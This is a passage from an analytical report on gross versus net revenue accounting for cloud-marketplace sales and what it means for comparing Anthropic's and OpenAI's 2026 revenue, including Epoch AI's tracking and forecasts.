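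One of the standard's examples is a travel company that sells airline tickets. Suppose it agrees to buy 100 seats at $200 each, must pay for them even if they go unsold, and sets its own prices. When it sells a seat for $260, it books $260 as revenue and $200 as a cost. It books the full price because it controlled the right to the seat before the traveler bought it, even though the airline is responsible for the flight. A website that sells the same seat for $260, passes that money to the airline and earns a $10 commission books only the $10, because it never controls the seat.

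When the travel company buys seats in advance, the airline is a supplier, not an agent. The travel company is its customer, so the airline books the wholesale price of $200 a seat as revenue.

An AI company that sells through a cloud partner is usually either the principal or a supplier. If it is the principal, the cloud partner is its agent, and the AI company books the full price the customer pays. If it is a supplier, the cloud partner is the principal, and the AI company books only what the partner pays it. Journalists call the second treatment net reporting, although strictly speaking the AI company subtracts nothing to reach the figure it books.

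### Claude on three clouds

When a bank uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, its developers choose Claude from Amazon's catalog, accept the terms, and send text to Amazon's servers. The charge appears on the bank's Amazon bill. Fortune (2026) described this as Amazon selling Claude to its enterprise customers, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) says that Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's models through their marketplaces. Amazon is therefore the seller in ordinary speech, but this doesn't establish who controls the service.

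The clouds divide the work differently. At the end of 2025, the arrangements were broadly these:

| | Contract with the customer | Price | Servers | Responsibility for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon for the cloud service, Anthropic's terms for the model | Amazon bills, at rates close to Anthropic's own | Amazon | Amazon for outages, Anthropic for copyright claims over Claude's output |
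| Claude on Google Cloud | Google for the cloud service, Anthropic's terms for the model | Google bills, at rates close to Anthropic's own | Google | Google for the hosting, Anthropic for the model |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft for the marketplace, Anthropic's terms for the model | Microsoft bills, at Anthropic's standard rates | Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

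Accountants first define what the customer is buying, and here there are two reasonable descriptions. If the bank is buying Claude's answers, Anthropic has a good claim to be the principal, because it built the model, decides when to replace it and sets the rules for its use. Amazon has the better claim if the bank is buying a secure service inside its Amazon account, with a choice of models from several companies.

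Amazon and Anthropic divide responsibility for Claude on Bedrock. Amazon gives customers credits when the service is down for too long. Anthropic promises to defend customers against copyright claims, and only Anthropic can retrain Claude if it writes bad code. By contrast, when Microsoft began offering Claude on Foundry in November 2025, it mainly handled billing and customer access, while Anthropic ran the model.

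Prices suggest that Anthropic is the seller, but not decisively. A customer pays about the same for a Claude token from Amazon as from Anthropic, as one would expect if Anthropic set the price. Amazon might also be matching Anthropic's price. Large customers negotiate discounts, and the best evidence would be whether Amazon can grant one on Claude without Anthropic's consent. That depends on the contract between the two companies, which they haven't published.

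Inventory risk is the hardest indicator to apply, since nobody can stockpile tokens. The nearest equivalent is the risk of having to pay for computing capacity even if demand falls. Anthropic has a lot of this risk. Rijo put its commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more by October. But Anthropic also uses computing capacity to train models and serve its direct customers. If Amazon runs Bedrock on capacity it would have to pay for anyway, Amazon bears the risk on Bedrock sales.

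Anthropic's best argument for being the seller is probably that the customer buys Claude from Anthropic, and Amazon runs the servers as Anthropic's subcontractor. The argument works well for Foundry and less well for Bedrock, because Amazon keeps the copies of Claude that serve its customers in accounts that Anthropic's staff cannot enter. This makes it difficult for Anthropic to direct Amazon's work, though a contract could still give Anthropic the right to decide what Amazon must provide.

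Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, gave Axios a simpler version of the test: who controls the relationship with the client, and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. The first part favors the cloud partners as the seller. The research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* notes that companies can buy Claude through purchasing arrangements they already have with a cloud provider, which is much of the reason for selling that way. The second part favors Anthropic, at least for the model itself.

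Gross reporting is therefore defensible for Anthropic, but not the obvious choice. It is easiest to justify for Foundry and hardest for Bedrock.

### OpenAI's models on Azure

OpenAI's case is simpler. An Azure customer signs Microsoft's contract, pays Microsoft's price and uses Microsoft's servers. Microsoft also promises a level of service and defends customers against copyright claims. These facts make Microsoft the principal, and OpenAI would have trouble persuading an auditor that it controlled the service.

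Axios reported that OpenAI, like Dresser in the memo, sees net revenue as more accurate. But if Microsoft controls the service, OpenAI has to leave out Microsoft's share, so it deserves no particular credit for doing so. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, a commentary from the analyst firm Futurum Group, says US rules permit both approaches. That is true for companies with different contracts, but a company can't choose freely between the two approaches for the same contract.

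OpenAI also doesn't have to account for sales through all its partners the same way. McKenna said OpenAI counts only the portion it keeps from "some" partner sales. If another cloud company sold OpenAI's models on terms like those for Claude on Foundry, OpenAI might have to report those sales gross.

The 20% that Microsoft passes on to OpenAI is better described as a royalty than as an agent's commission. An agent earns a commission by finding customers for someone else's product, but on Azure, Microsoft finds the customers and OpenAI supplies the technology. Microsoft has licensed that technology since 2020, when it acquired an exclusive license to GPT-3. Under ASC 606, a company that licenses its intellectual property for a percentage of sales generally books the royalty as those sales happen, which is consistent with what reporters have described.

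OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, offer some support. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, noted that the accounts list $303 million of revenue from Microsoft. OpenAI would not normally record Azure users' payments as revenue from Microsoft if it considered those users its own customers. This is only suggestive, because the accounts, as reported, don't identify what Microsoft was paying for. If the full $303 million was a 20% royalty, Azure customers spent about $1.5 billion on OpenAI's models in 2025, far below the $10 billion a year implied by Albergotti's figure.

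The distinction is another reason not to read Albergotti's gross total as OpenAI's revenue. Similarly, a novelist who earns $2 on a $20 book reports $2 of income and isn't hiding the other $18.

A royalty also comes with fewer costs. Microsoft pays for the servers out of the 80 cents it keeps of each dollar, so OpenAI can keep most of its 20 cents. Anthropic may have to pay for computing out of its own share. Suppose, with invented amounts, that a cloud partner keeps 30 cents of each dollar spent on Claude and passes on 70, and Anthropic pays 40 cents for computing. Anthropic's net revenue is 70 cents to OpenAI's 20, but after computing costs it has 30 cents left to OpenAI's 20. If the partner pays for the computing instead, Anthropic keeps all 70 cents. Putting both companies on a net basis therefore removes the difference in how they count revenue, but there may still be a large difference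 in how much of it they keep after computing costs.

### What Anthropic filed

In July, Cape Fear Advisors, a research newsletter by Greg Collins, listed whether Anthropic reported revenue gross or net among the questions that only the company's S-1 could answer. Anthropic had filed only a confidential draft by then. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The same day, *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that Anthropic books its sales through cloud marketplaces gross.

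So Anthropic kept its method when it had to present accounts to the SEC, which further weakens Dresser's argument that net reporting is the standard for public companies.

We know which method Anthropic used, but not how it justified it. It could have relied mainly on its responsibility for the model or on its control over prices, and the argument could differ for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The contracts would help answer this, but Anthropic did not file them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits attached to the S-1, which include office leases, a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but no agreement to resell Claude. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file.

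According to Sacra's summary of the accounts, no single customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic counted Amazon as the buyer of everything sold on Bedrock, Amazon would probably have exceeded that threshold, unless Bedrock sales were quite small. The figure is therefore consistent with Anthropic counting the bank in the earlier example, rather than Amazon, as its customer. Sacra also reports that 79% of revenue came from usage and 21% from subscriptions, but that split doesn't separate cloud sales from direct ones.

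Anthropic's 2 November amendment to the S-1 added third-quarter results, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The amendment does not seem to have changed how Anthropic counts revenue. Sacra, which used the amended filing, gives revenue of $4.731 billion for the first quarter and $11.555 billion for the second, the same amounts that Rijo reported from the October version. A switch to net reporting would have lowered both figures, because Anthropic would have had to restate those quarters.

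The cloud partners' accounts could be another way to check whether Anthropic is the principal. If it is, Amazon, Google and Microsoft should be counting only their own cuts as revenue from Claude. If a partner also booked the full price, both companies would be claiming to control the same service. But the accounts are of little help, because Claude sales are a small part of much larger cloud businesses. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that neither Microsoft nor Google's parent, Alphabet, had named Anthropic in its 2026 filings. Amazon had, but mainly to describe its own role as Anthropic's investor and supplier.

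### The SEC's review

The cover of the S-1 carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, so a public filing does not mean the SEC endorses the accounting. But SEC staff do read these documents and write to the company about anything that seems incomplete or doubtful. McKenna expected each company's arguments to the SEC to affect which accounting method it ends up using.

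Those letters eventually become public, and Axios expected Anthropic's to include the justification for its accounting. SEC staff can ask about specific contracts. In May, they asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its computing agreement with Anthropic as an important contract, and the letter became public in July. Staff could ask Anthropic the same about its agreements to sell Claude through Amazon and Google.

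The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after completing a review before it releases its letters to and from the company. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and filed the final prospectus the next morning, so the letters were not due until mid-December at the earliest. They may not discuss cloud sales, because SEC staff had no reason to write about the subject if they accepted Anthropic's explanation in the draft.

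Anthropic's auditor had to accept the revenue policy to approve the annual accounts. But an auditor doesn't have to name the areas it found hardest to judge until a company's first annual report after going public, as Cape Fear Advisors explained in July. Revenue recognition will probably be one of those areas. If so, investors will learn how the auditor tested Anthropic's claim to be the principal.

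### The view that the totals cannot be ranked

Some observers concluded instead that nobody should rank the two companies by their published totals. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, told Axios that accounting was "more of an art than a science". McKenna told Axios that companies "with the same business model" can "come to a different conclusion" about whether to report gross or net. The answer depends on their contracts with customers and on how they make their case to the SEC.

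Uber's British business shows how much the contract matters. In 2022, after a court ruling about the status of its drivers, Uber rewrote its contracts in Britain so that it provided the ride itself instead of acting as an agent for the driver. It then began to count the whole fare there as revenue. Its British revenue jumped, mostly because of the new contracts, although passengers were taking the same trips at similar prices.

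The Decoder similarly wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both follow US accounting rules but that their numbers are difficult to compare. Futurum Group warned investors that Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with the revenue most public software companies report.

This objection to the April headlines is correct. The $6 billion gap between the two announcements reflects differences in contracts as well as sales.

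Anthropic and OpenAI can both follow the accounting rules and still measure different things, but with enough information one can convert between the two measurements. Uber did this for its investors by publishing gross bookings, a total based on what passengers pay, alongside its revenue. The change in Britain did not affect how Uber calculated that total. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published an equivalent figure, which makes comparing them harder but not impossible.

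The conversion needs only two facts about each company, namely how much customers spend on its models through cloud partners and what share the partners keep. For a company that reports gross, the net figure is:

net revenue = reported revenue − (customers' spending through cloud partners × the partners' share)

For a company that reports net, one adds the same amount instead. The result is the same whether or not Anthropic is right to call itself the principal, so nobody has to decide whose accounting policy is better.

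Nobody disputes the direction of the adjustment, so only its size is left to estimate. That estimate doesn't have to be exact to settle the ranking. If Anthropic stays ahead under every plausible estimate of the partners' share, then it was ahead, even if nobody knows by how much.

Ward preferred to watch Anthropic's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a common measure of operating profit, which is the same under gross and net reporting. But profit doesn't show which company sells more, because a company that spends heavily on training new models can have far higher sales than its rival and a larger loss.

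The cost of running the models is the better reason for caution. Even if the partners' shares were known exactly, a dollar of OpenAI's royalties and a dollar of Anthropic's net cloud revenue may leave the two companies with very different amounts after they pay for computing. An adjusted comparison can show which company had more revenue in April, but not which had the better business.

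## How large the cloud adjustment is

For the April comparison, it is easiest to work out the effect of net reporting as a percentage of Anthropic's revenue:

reduction = share of revenue sold through cloud partners × share of those sales that the partners keep

For example, if a company makes half its sales through partners that keep 20 cents of each dollar, its net revenue is 10% lower than its gross revenue (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

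Anthropic's $30 billion run rate would have had to be 17% lower to match OpenAI's in April if OpenAI's was $25 billion, or 20% lower if it was $24 billion. Dresser's $8 billion adjustment would lower it by 27%.

### What Anthropic's partners keep

Reuters obtained the confidential draft of Anthropic's S-1 in September, about a month before the public version. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's Chinese-language account of the Reuters report, gives both percentages for 2025. About $2.16 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon and Google. Anthropic paid them about $351 million for distribution, which Reuters calculated as 16 cents of each dollar they sold. Multiplying 47% by 16% gives a reduction of about 7.5%, less than half the reduction needed for Anthropic to tie with OpenAI in April.

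EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts cloud marketplaces at 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026. That is a reasonable estimate for April, because the four weeks behind the $30 billion figure fell near the middle of that half-year. The cloud share had risen from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, but the rise seems to have stopped there. At 48%, Anthropic's cloud sales were running at $14.4 billion a year. If the partners still kept 16 cents of each dollar, their cut was $2.3 billion and Anthropic's net run rate was $27.7 billion.

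If cloud partners kept 16% of the sales they handled, even a large error in the cloud share would not change the ranking. If Anthropic had sold everything through them, they would have kept $4.8 billion, leaving $25.2 billion, still slightly more than OpenAI's run rate. At a cloud share of 48%, the partners would have had to keep 35 to 42 cents of each dollar of cloud sales for OpenAI to match Anthropic, and 56 cents for Dresser's figure to be right.

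But the cut has changed over time. *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarizes a February analysis by The Information of Anthropic's past payments and forecasts. Anthropic paid its partners about $1.3 million as their cut of sales in 2024. The Information expected the amount to reach about $360 million for 2025, $1.9 billion for 2026 and $6.4 billion for 2027. These payments are separate from the $80 billion or more that Anthropic expected to pay the same companies through 2029 to run Claude on their servers.

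The estimate for 2025 was within 3% of the amount in the draft S-1, which is a good reason to take the forecasts seriously. PYMNTS put the payments at roughly a tenth of Anthropic's projected revenue. On $30 billion, that would be $3 billion, leaving Anthropic with $27 billion. If 48% of sales went through clouds, the partners would keep about 21 cents of each dollar of those sales, up from 16 in 2025.

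The forecast of $1.9 billion for 2026 is more useful as a percentage than in dollars, because Anthropic grew much faster than it had planned. Its cloud sales in the first half of the year came to about $7.8 billion. At 16%, the partners' cut for those six months would be about $1.25 billion, two thirds of the forecast for the whole year.

The $1.3 million for 2024 may be correct, though it looks like a misprint. Customers spent roughly $120 million on Claude through the clouds that year, so the partners would have kept only about one cent of each dollar. Sources told The Information that Amazon had received about half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through its cloud, meaning half of the revenue left after Anthropic pays to run Claude on Amazon's servers. If computing costs used up nearly all the revenue in 2024, there was hardly any profit to share.

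Such an arrangement would also explain why the cut grew, and it limits how large the cut could have been in April. If 16 cents was half of the gross profit in 2025, the whole profit was 32 cents of each dollar and computing cost the other 68. A tie in April would require a gross profit of 69 to 83 cents, more than twice as much as in 2025. Dresser's $8 billion would be impossible on these terms, because it requires a cut of 56 cents, and half of the profit can't exceed 50 cents of each dollar even if Claude costs nothing to run. Google may have negotiated different terms, and so may Microsoft, which began selling Claude only in November 2025. But they would have to keep far more than Amazon does to bring the average up to 56 cents.

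Axios's range of 6% to 10%, from a source familiar with Anthropic's finances, dates from September, when Anthropic was more than twice as large as in April. The range may not apply to April, because the cloud share and the partners' cut could both have changed over the summer. However, the 2025 figures give 7.5% and the February forecast gives about 10%. The reduction in April could be 17% or more only if the partners' cut more than doubled in the spring and then fell back by September. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own finances, but the company is legally liable for false statements in its prospectus.

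In September, Axios put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion, and used the range to test the gap. Net reporting would have reduced Anthropic's lead from $25 billion to between $19 billion and $21 billion. Anthropic's figure would have had to fall by 38% to match OpenAI's. In April, the lead was small enough that net reporting could plausibly have reversed it.

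OpenAI also told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to a June Reuters report cited by 龙. This claim is vaguer than Dresser's number but holds up better. An overstatement of $2 billion to $3 billion in April fits it, but is too small to put OpenAI ahead.

### OpenAI's sales on Azure

Comparing gross revenue requires an estimate of how much customers spent on OpenAI's models through Azure. Albergotti's figure of "up to $8 billion" implies about $10 billion a year. The ranking would change if the $8 billion was too high by about a third, which is quite possible for an upper limit.

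OpenAI's 2025 accounts suggest that this estimate of Azure's sales of OpenAI models was too high. If the $303 million from Microsoft was all royalties, those sales were $1.5 billion in 2025 and would have had to grow more than sixfold by April to match the estimate, while OpenAI's total run rate was growing by about 8% a month. If they had instead reached $4 billion a year, counting them gross would add $3.2 billion to OpenAI's run rate, for a total of $27 billion to $28 billion, and Anthropic would lead on gross revenue as well.

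The grossed-up figure that OpenAI gave investors in September, however, supports an adjustment of about the size Albergotti proposed. It was 40% higher than OpenAI's usual figure, and Albergotti's $8 billion would have increased the April figure by a third. But by September OpenAI could sell its models through other clouds, and its terms with Microsoft had changed, so the two adjustments may not cover the same kinds of sales.

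OpenAI may therefore have been ahead on gross revenue, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Anthropic was ahead on net revenue. Anthropic's prospectus contains both numbers needed to calculate its net revenue, while nobody has published OpenAI's Azure sales.

### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

SiliconANGLE (2026) explained that until late April, OpenAI and Microsoft each paid the other a share of their AI revenue. Both shares were 20%, which makes them easy to confuse. Microsoft paid OpenAI a cut of Azure sales, and OpenAI counted that cut as revenue. OpenAI pays Microsoft out of its own sales, such as ChatGPT subscriptions, and reports its revenue before deducting those payments.

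On a run rate of $24 billion or $25 billion, OpenAI would pay Microsoft about $5 billion a year and keep $19 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI was giving up a fifth of its revenue, compared with the tenth or less that Anthropic's partners kept. According to Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*, OpenAI projected more than $13 billion in revenue-share payments for 2026 and 2027 together, mostly to Microsoft. The Information forecast $8.3 billion for Anthropic's partners over the same two years.

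Net reporting would not normally remove these payments, because Microsoft doesn't sell the ChatGPT subscriptions it gets a share of. But Anthropic's lead is larger than in the original announcements if we compare the revenue each company keeps after paying its cloud partners their share.

On 27 April, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that, in exchange, Microsoft would no longer pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling the models on its cloud.

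OpenAI still has to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but the total now has a cap and the payments run through 2030, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Under the previous agreement, from October 2025, they would have run through 2032. The Information later put the cap at $38 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. At its April revenue, OpenAI would take almost eight years to pay that much, so the cap will matter only if the company keeps growing.

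The amendment came too late to affect either April figure, but it complicates later comparisons. Once Microsoft stops paying, OpenAI can no longer count 20 cents of each dollar of Azure sales as revenue. If Albergotti's figure is right, that would lower OpenAI's run rate by about $2 billion even if customers bought as much as before. A gross revenue estimate would then have to add the whole dollar instead of 80 cents.

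### Gross and net comparisons

Applied to the April run rates, the corrections give these results:

| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reported | $30 billion | $24–25 billion | Anthropic ahead by $5–6 billion |
| Both gross, with Albergotti's figure | $30 billion | up to $32–33 billion | OpenAI ahead by up to $2–3 billion |
| Both net, with the 6–10% reduction from Axios | $27–28 billion | $24–25 billion | Anthropic ahead by $2–4 billion |
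| Both net, with Dresser's $8 billion | $22 billion | $24–25 billion | OpenAI ahead by $2–3 billion |
| Both net at 6–10%, with OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also deducted | $27–28 billion | $19–20 billion | Anthropic ahead by $7–9 billion |

OpenAI leads only in the two comparisons that use an $8 billion correction. Dresser's correction doesn't fit the figures in Anthropic's draft S-1, so the net comparison at 6% to 10% is much more credible than hers. Albergotti's comparison could be right, but only if the true addition was close to the upper limit.

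The net comparison is closer than it looks because Anthropic's figure is from 6 April and OpenAI's is from 31 March or earlier. On 31 March, Anthropic's run rate was probably a little under $28 billion, so a reduction of 10% to 14% would have made it equal to OpenAI's. A reduction of 6% to 10% would have left $25 billion to $26 billion, which is between zero and about $2 billion more than OpenAI's. If Anthropic overtook OpenAI on net revenue, it probably did so in the last days of March.

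Gross and net revenue can rank the companies differently because Microsoft keeps so much more of each dollar than Anthropic's partners do. Take OpenAI's run rate as $24 billion and Albergotti's estimate as correct:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | $15.6 billion | $22 billion |
| Customers' spending through cloud partners | $14.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Gross revenue | $30 billion | $32 billion |
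| Partners' cut | $2.3 billion | $8 billion |
| Net revenue | $27.7 billion | $24 billion |

OpenAI goes from $2 billion ahead to almost $4 billion behind, although customers have spent exactly the same amounts.

Gross revenue is the better measure of demand, because a bank that uses OpenAI's models through Azure has chosen them over Claude just as much as a bank that pays OpenAI directly. Net revenue is more useful for comparing how much each company can spend.

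OpenAI was well ahead in direct sales, which show how much each company depends on others to reach its customers. Its lead would be larger if its Azure business was smaller than Albergotti's figure implies. Anthropic also relies on its partners to collect payments. 龙 reports that customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025, and that Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it.

Comparing net revenue still favors Anthropic in one respect, because Anthropic pays for computing on its cloud sales and OpenAI does not. If Amazon took the average cut of 16 cents per dollar in 2025, and that was half of the gross profit, Anthropic had 84 cents of net revenue from each dollar spent on Claude through Amazon. It then spent 68 cents on computing and kept 16. OpenAI could keep all 20 cents it received from each dollar spent on its models through Azure. On these assumptions, Anthropic had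 about four times as much net revenue per dollar as OpenAI, but slightly less money left after computing costs.

This difference is large enough to change the ranking. Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft had paid to run Claude themselves and given Anthropic a royalty of 16 cents on each dollar, much as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Anthropic would have received $2.3 billion from its cloud sales instead of $12.1 billion, and its April run rate would have been about $18 billion, well below OpenAI's. This calculation assumes that Amazon's terms and the 2025 computing costs applied to all of Anthropic's cloud sales in April. Anthropic did not have such contracts, so the result is not an estimate of its revenue under net reporting. Dresser objected only to Anthropic counting its partners' cut.

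## What Epoch AI's revenue tracking shows

Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute, made the forecast SaaStr mentioned in April, which had Anthropic passing OpenAI in August. That date was more than four months too late. Epoch AI also publishes a free database of AI companies' finances that covers both companies. Its later figures put Anthropic ahead, but they use each company's own method of counting cloud sales.

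### How the database is made

*Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) says Epoch AI built the database to help researchers, policymakers and the public follow the industry. The database began with 30 revenue records and had 74 by autumn 2026.

Epoch AI's staff collect figures only from public sources: company announcements, executives' statements and press reports. The press reports usually rely on insiders or leaked documents. Each record has the date the figure applies to, the date the source published it, links to the sources and a note on the evidence. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) defines three confidence ratings. "Confident" means an official or primary source gives a specific figure. "Likely" means the figure comes from a credible secondhand source, such as a news report with insider sources, and "Uncertain" means the evidence is weaker.

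By these definitions, Anthropic's $30 billion run rate and OpenAI's $2 billion a month should both be rated "Confident", and The Information's report that OpenAI had passed $25 billion should be rated "Likely". But the ratings describe the quality of the source, not whether two companies count the same things as revenue, so even two "Confident" figures may not be directly comparable.

The database also mixes different kinds of annual figures. Some sources report annualized revenue and others annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI expects the two to be similar for most AI companies. Epoch AI also multiplies some quarterly totals by four, which understates the current run rate of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Four times Anthropic's first-quarter revenue is about $19 billion, but its run rate at the end of that quarter was around $30 billion.

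### How it treats cloud sales

Epoch AI counts OpenAI's cloud sales net and Anthropic's gross, so its figures for the two companies are not on the same basis. For OpenAI in September 2026, it records the Financial Times' figure of $50 billion. In a note, it rejects the grossed-up figure of $70 billion because that includes cloud revenue OpenAI never received. For Anthropic, it uses the company's published run rates without subtracting the cloud partners' cut.

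This policy makes sense for a database of reported figures, because converting them would add Epoch AI's guesses to the companies' numbers. But ranking the companies directly from the database repeats the comparison made in the April headlines.

*OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI's own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that The Information traced the $70 billion to one investor's estimate, made after Sarah Friar said that OpenAI's run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Mills and the Financial Times, by contrast, both described the figure as a calculation of cloud sales. The investor may have applied the growth to the wrong starting figure, since news outlets had put the run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, and 1.7 times $40 billion is $68 billion. If so, the $70 billion is not evidence of the size of OpenAI's cloud sales, and Albergotti's estimate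 loses some of its support.

### The figures for spring 2026

Epoch AI used these run rates in two newsletters in August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and an update by You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*:

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | no figure | $30 billion |
| February 2026 | no figure | over $25 billion | no figure |
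| End of March | no figure | no figure | about $55 billion |
| May | over $47 billion | no figure | no figure |
| July and August | $65 billion | over $40 billion | $105 billion |

If OpenAI made up $24 billion or $25 billion of the combined total at the end of March, Anthropic made up $30 billion or $31 billion. This is consistent with Krishna Rao's figure for the end of the quarter and higher than the $28 billion that smooth growth would imply.

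If Anthropic's run rate at the end of March was $30 billion rather than $28 billion, it led OpenAI by $2 billion to $4 billion even after a 6% to 10% reduction for the net comparison. However, You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

The database's figures could go out of date quickly. The chart site Voronoi (2026) used them to put OpenAI at about $24 billion and Anthropic at about $19 billion in "early 2026". The $19 billion matches reports from the beginning of March, and the $24 billion matches OpenAI's announcement on March 31. By then Anthropic's run rate had probably risen to $28 billion or more, so the chart showed OpenAI $5 billion ahead when it was already behind by the companies' own counts.

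By May, this kind of mistake was less likely to change which company came out ahead. Evans (2026) compared Anthropic's $47 billion with reports that OpenAI had recently passed $30 billion. Taking 10% off Anthropic's figure for the cloud partners' cut would still leave it more than $12 billion ahead.

### The February projection

In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated when Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI's revenue. It fitted an exponential trend to each company's run rates, starting from when the company first reported $1 billion a year. The trend for Anthropic grew 10 times a year (90% interval 8 to 12), and the trend for OpenAI grew 3.4 times a year (3.3 to 3.6). The two trends crossed in August 2026 at roughly $43 billion a year, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

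The method had worked before. In 2025, Epoch AI projected from OpenAI's growth of 3.2 times a year that the company's run rate would pass $20 billion by the end of that year, and it reached $21.4 billion.

Still, Epoch AI doubted that Anthropic could keep growing so fast. In a shorter version of the analysis, it called extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because companies growing at this rate often slow down as they get bigger. The interval covered only the statistical noise in past figures, not the chance that the trend would change. One reader commented that Anthropic would be "lucky to reach parity with OpenAI by the end of the year", partly because Codex would win back some coding customers.

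Epoch AI also found some evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed. A second fit, which allowed the growth rate to change once, put the change in July 2025, after which revenue grew 7x a year instead of 10x. A statistical test that penalizes extra complexity gave this fit moderate support over the first, with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. This fit moved the date when Anthropic was expected to overtake OpenAI to December 2026.

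The companies' own forecasts implied a still later date. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026, and Anthropic was projecting 4 times or less. If their run rates grew 2.2 and 4 times a year from the end of 2025, the companies would be level around the middle of 2027.

### What the trend implied for April

Since the lines cross at $43 billion in August, one can work back four months to find what they implied for April:

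Anthropic: $43 billion ÷ 10^(4/12) = about $20 billion

OpenAI: $43 billion ÷ 3.4^(4/12) = about $29 billion

| | Trend for April | Reported figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $20 billion | over $30 billion | 50% above the trend |
| OpenAI | $29 billion | $24–25 billion | about 15% below the trend |

Anthropic's revenue was about two months ahead of Epoch AI's projection and OpenAI's was about a month and a half behind, which both made the crossing earlier. On the reported figures, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second half of March at around $25 billion, well below the $43 billion Epoch AI had projected. March was within the projection's 90% interval, near its early end.

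Anthropic's growth was the larger surprise, and was just enough on its own to put it ahead. If OpenAI had stayed on its trend, the April comparison would have been $30 billion to $29 billion. A cloud adjustment of 6% to 10% would then have put Anthropic slightly behind, so its April lead on net revenue also depended on OpenAI's slow first quarter.

OpenAI's run rate grew by only 12% to 17% in those three months, while the trend implied 36%. Even the 2.2-fold annual growth that OpenAI reportedly budgeted for would require about 22% a quarter, if the budget referred to run rate and assumed steady growth. The shortfall is consistent with Berber Jin's report that OpenAI missed revenue targets.

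For Anthropic, the second fit did better on the statistical test but gave the worse forecast. If OpenAI stayed on its trend until December, the two companies' revenue lines would meet then at about $65 billion. Working back from that point at growth of 7 times a year gives Anthropic only $18 billion in April, well below its $30 billion run rate. The apparent slowdown in late 2025 was present in the data but didn't help predict revenue in the spring.

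You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. They compare this to the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If they are right, a curve fitted mostly to earlier revenue could not have predicted the jump in Anthropic's revenue.

At the growth rates Epoch AI expected, Anthropic's revenue would gain on OpenAI's by a factor of about 2.9 a year (10 ÷ 3.4). At that pace, an accounting adjustment that cut Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10% would have delayed the crossing by three to five weeks. Raising OpenAI's revenue by a third, in proportion to Semafor's upper limit of $8 billion, would have delayed it by about three months, to November. Anthropic actually grew so much faster that spring that either adjustment would have delayed the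 crossing by only weeks.

### The August update

By 27 August, You and Bye were treating the overtaking as settled, writing that Anthropic had been "coming from behind and overtaking its initially larger rival". They warned in a footnote that the accounting difference inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, but did not estimate by how much.

Anthropic led in August on either basis. Reducing its $65 billion by 10% leaves $58.5 billion, and raising OpenAI's $40 billion by a third gives about $53 billion. The update is much weaker evidence about April, when the gap was only $5 billion or $6 billion. You and Bye didn't say when Anthropic overtook OpenAI, and mentioned it mainly to explain why they preferred to look at the two companies' combined growth.

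OpenAI's $40 billion also included the share of Azure sales that Microsoft had stopped paying around April, Dina reports, though this became public only later. Leaving that money out would widen Anthropic's lead in August. It would also make OpenAI's growth from April to August look slower, because the April figure properly included it.

### How independent the tracking is

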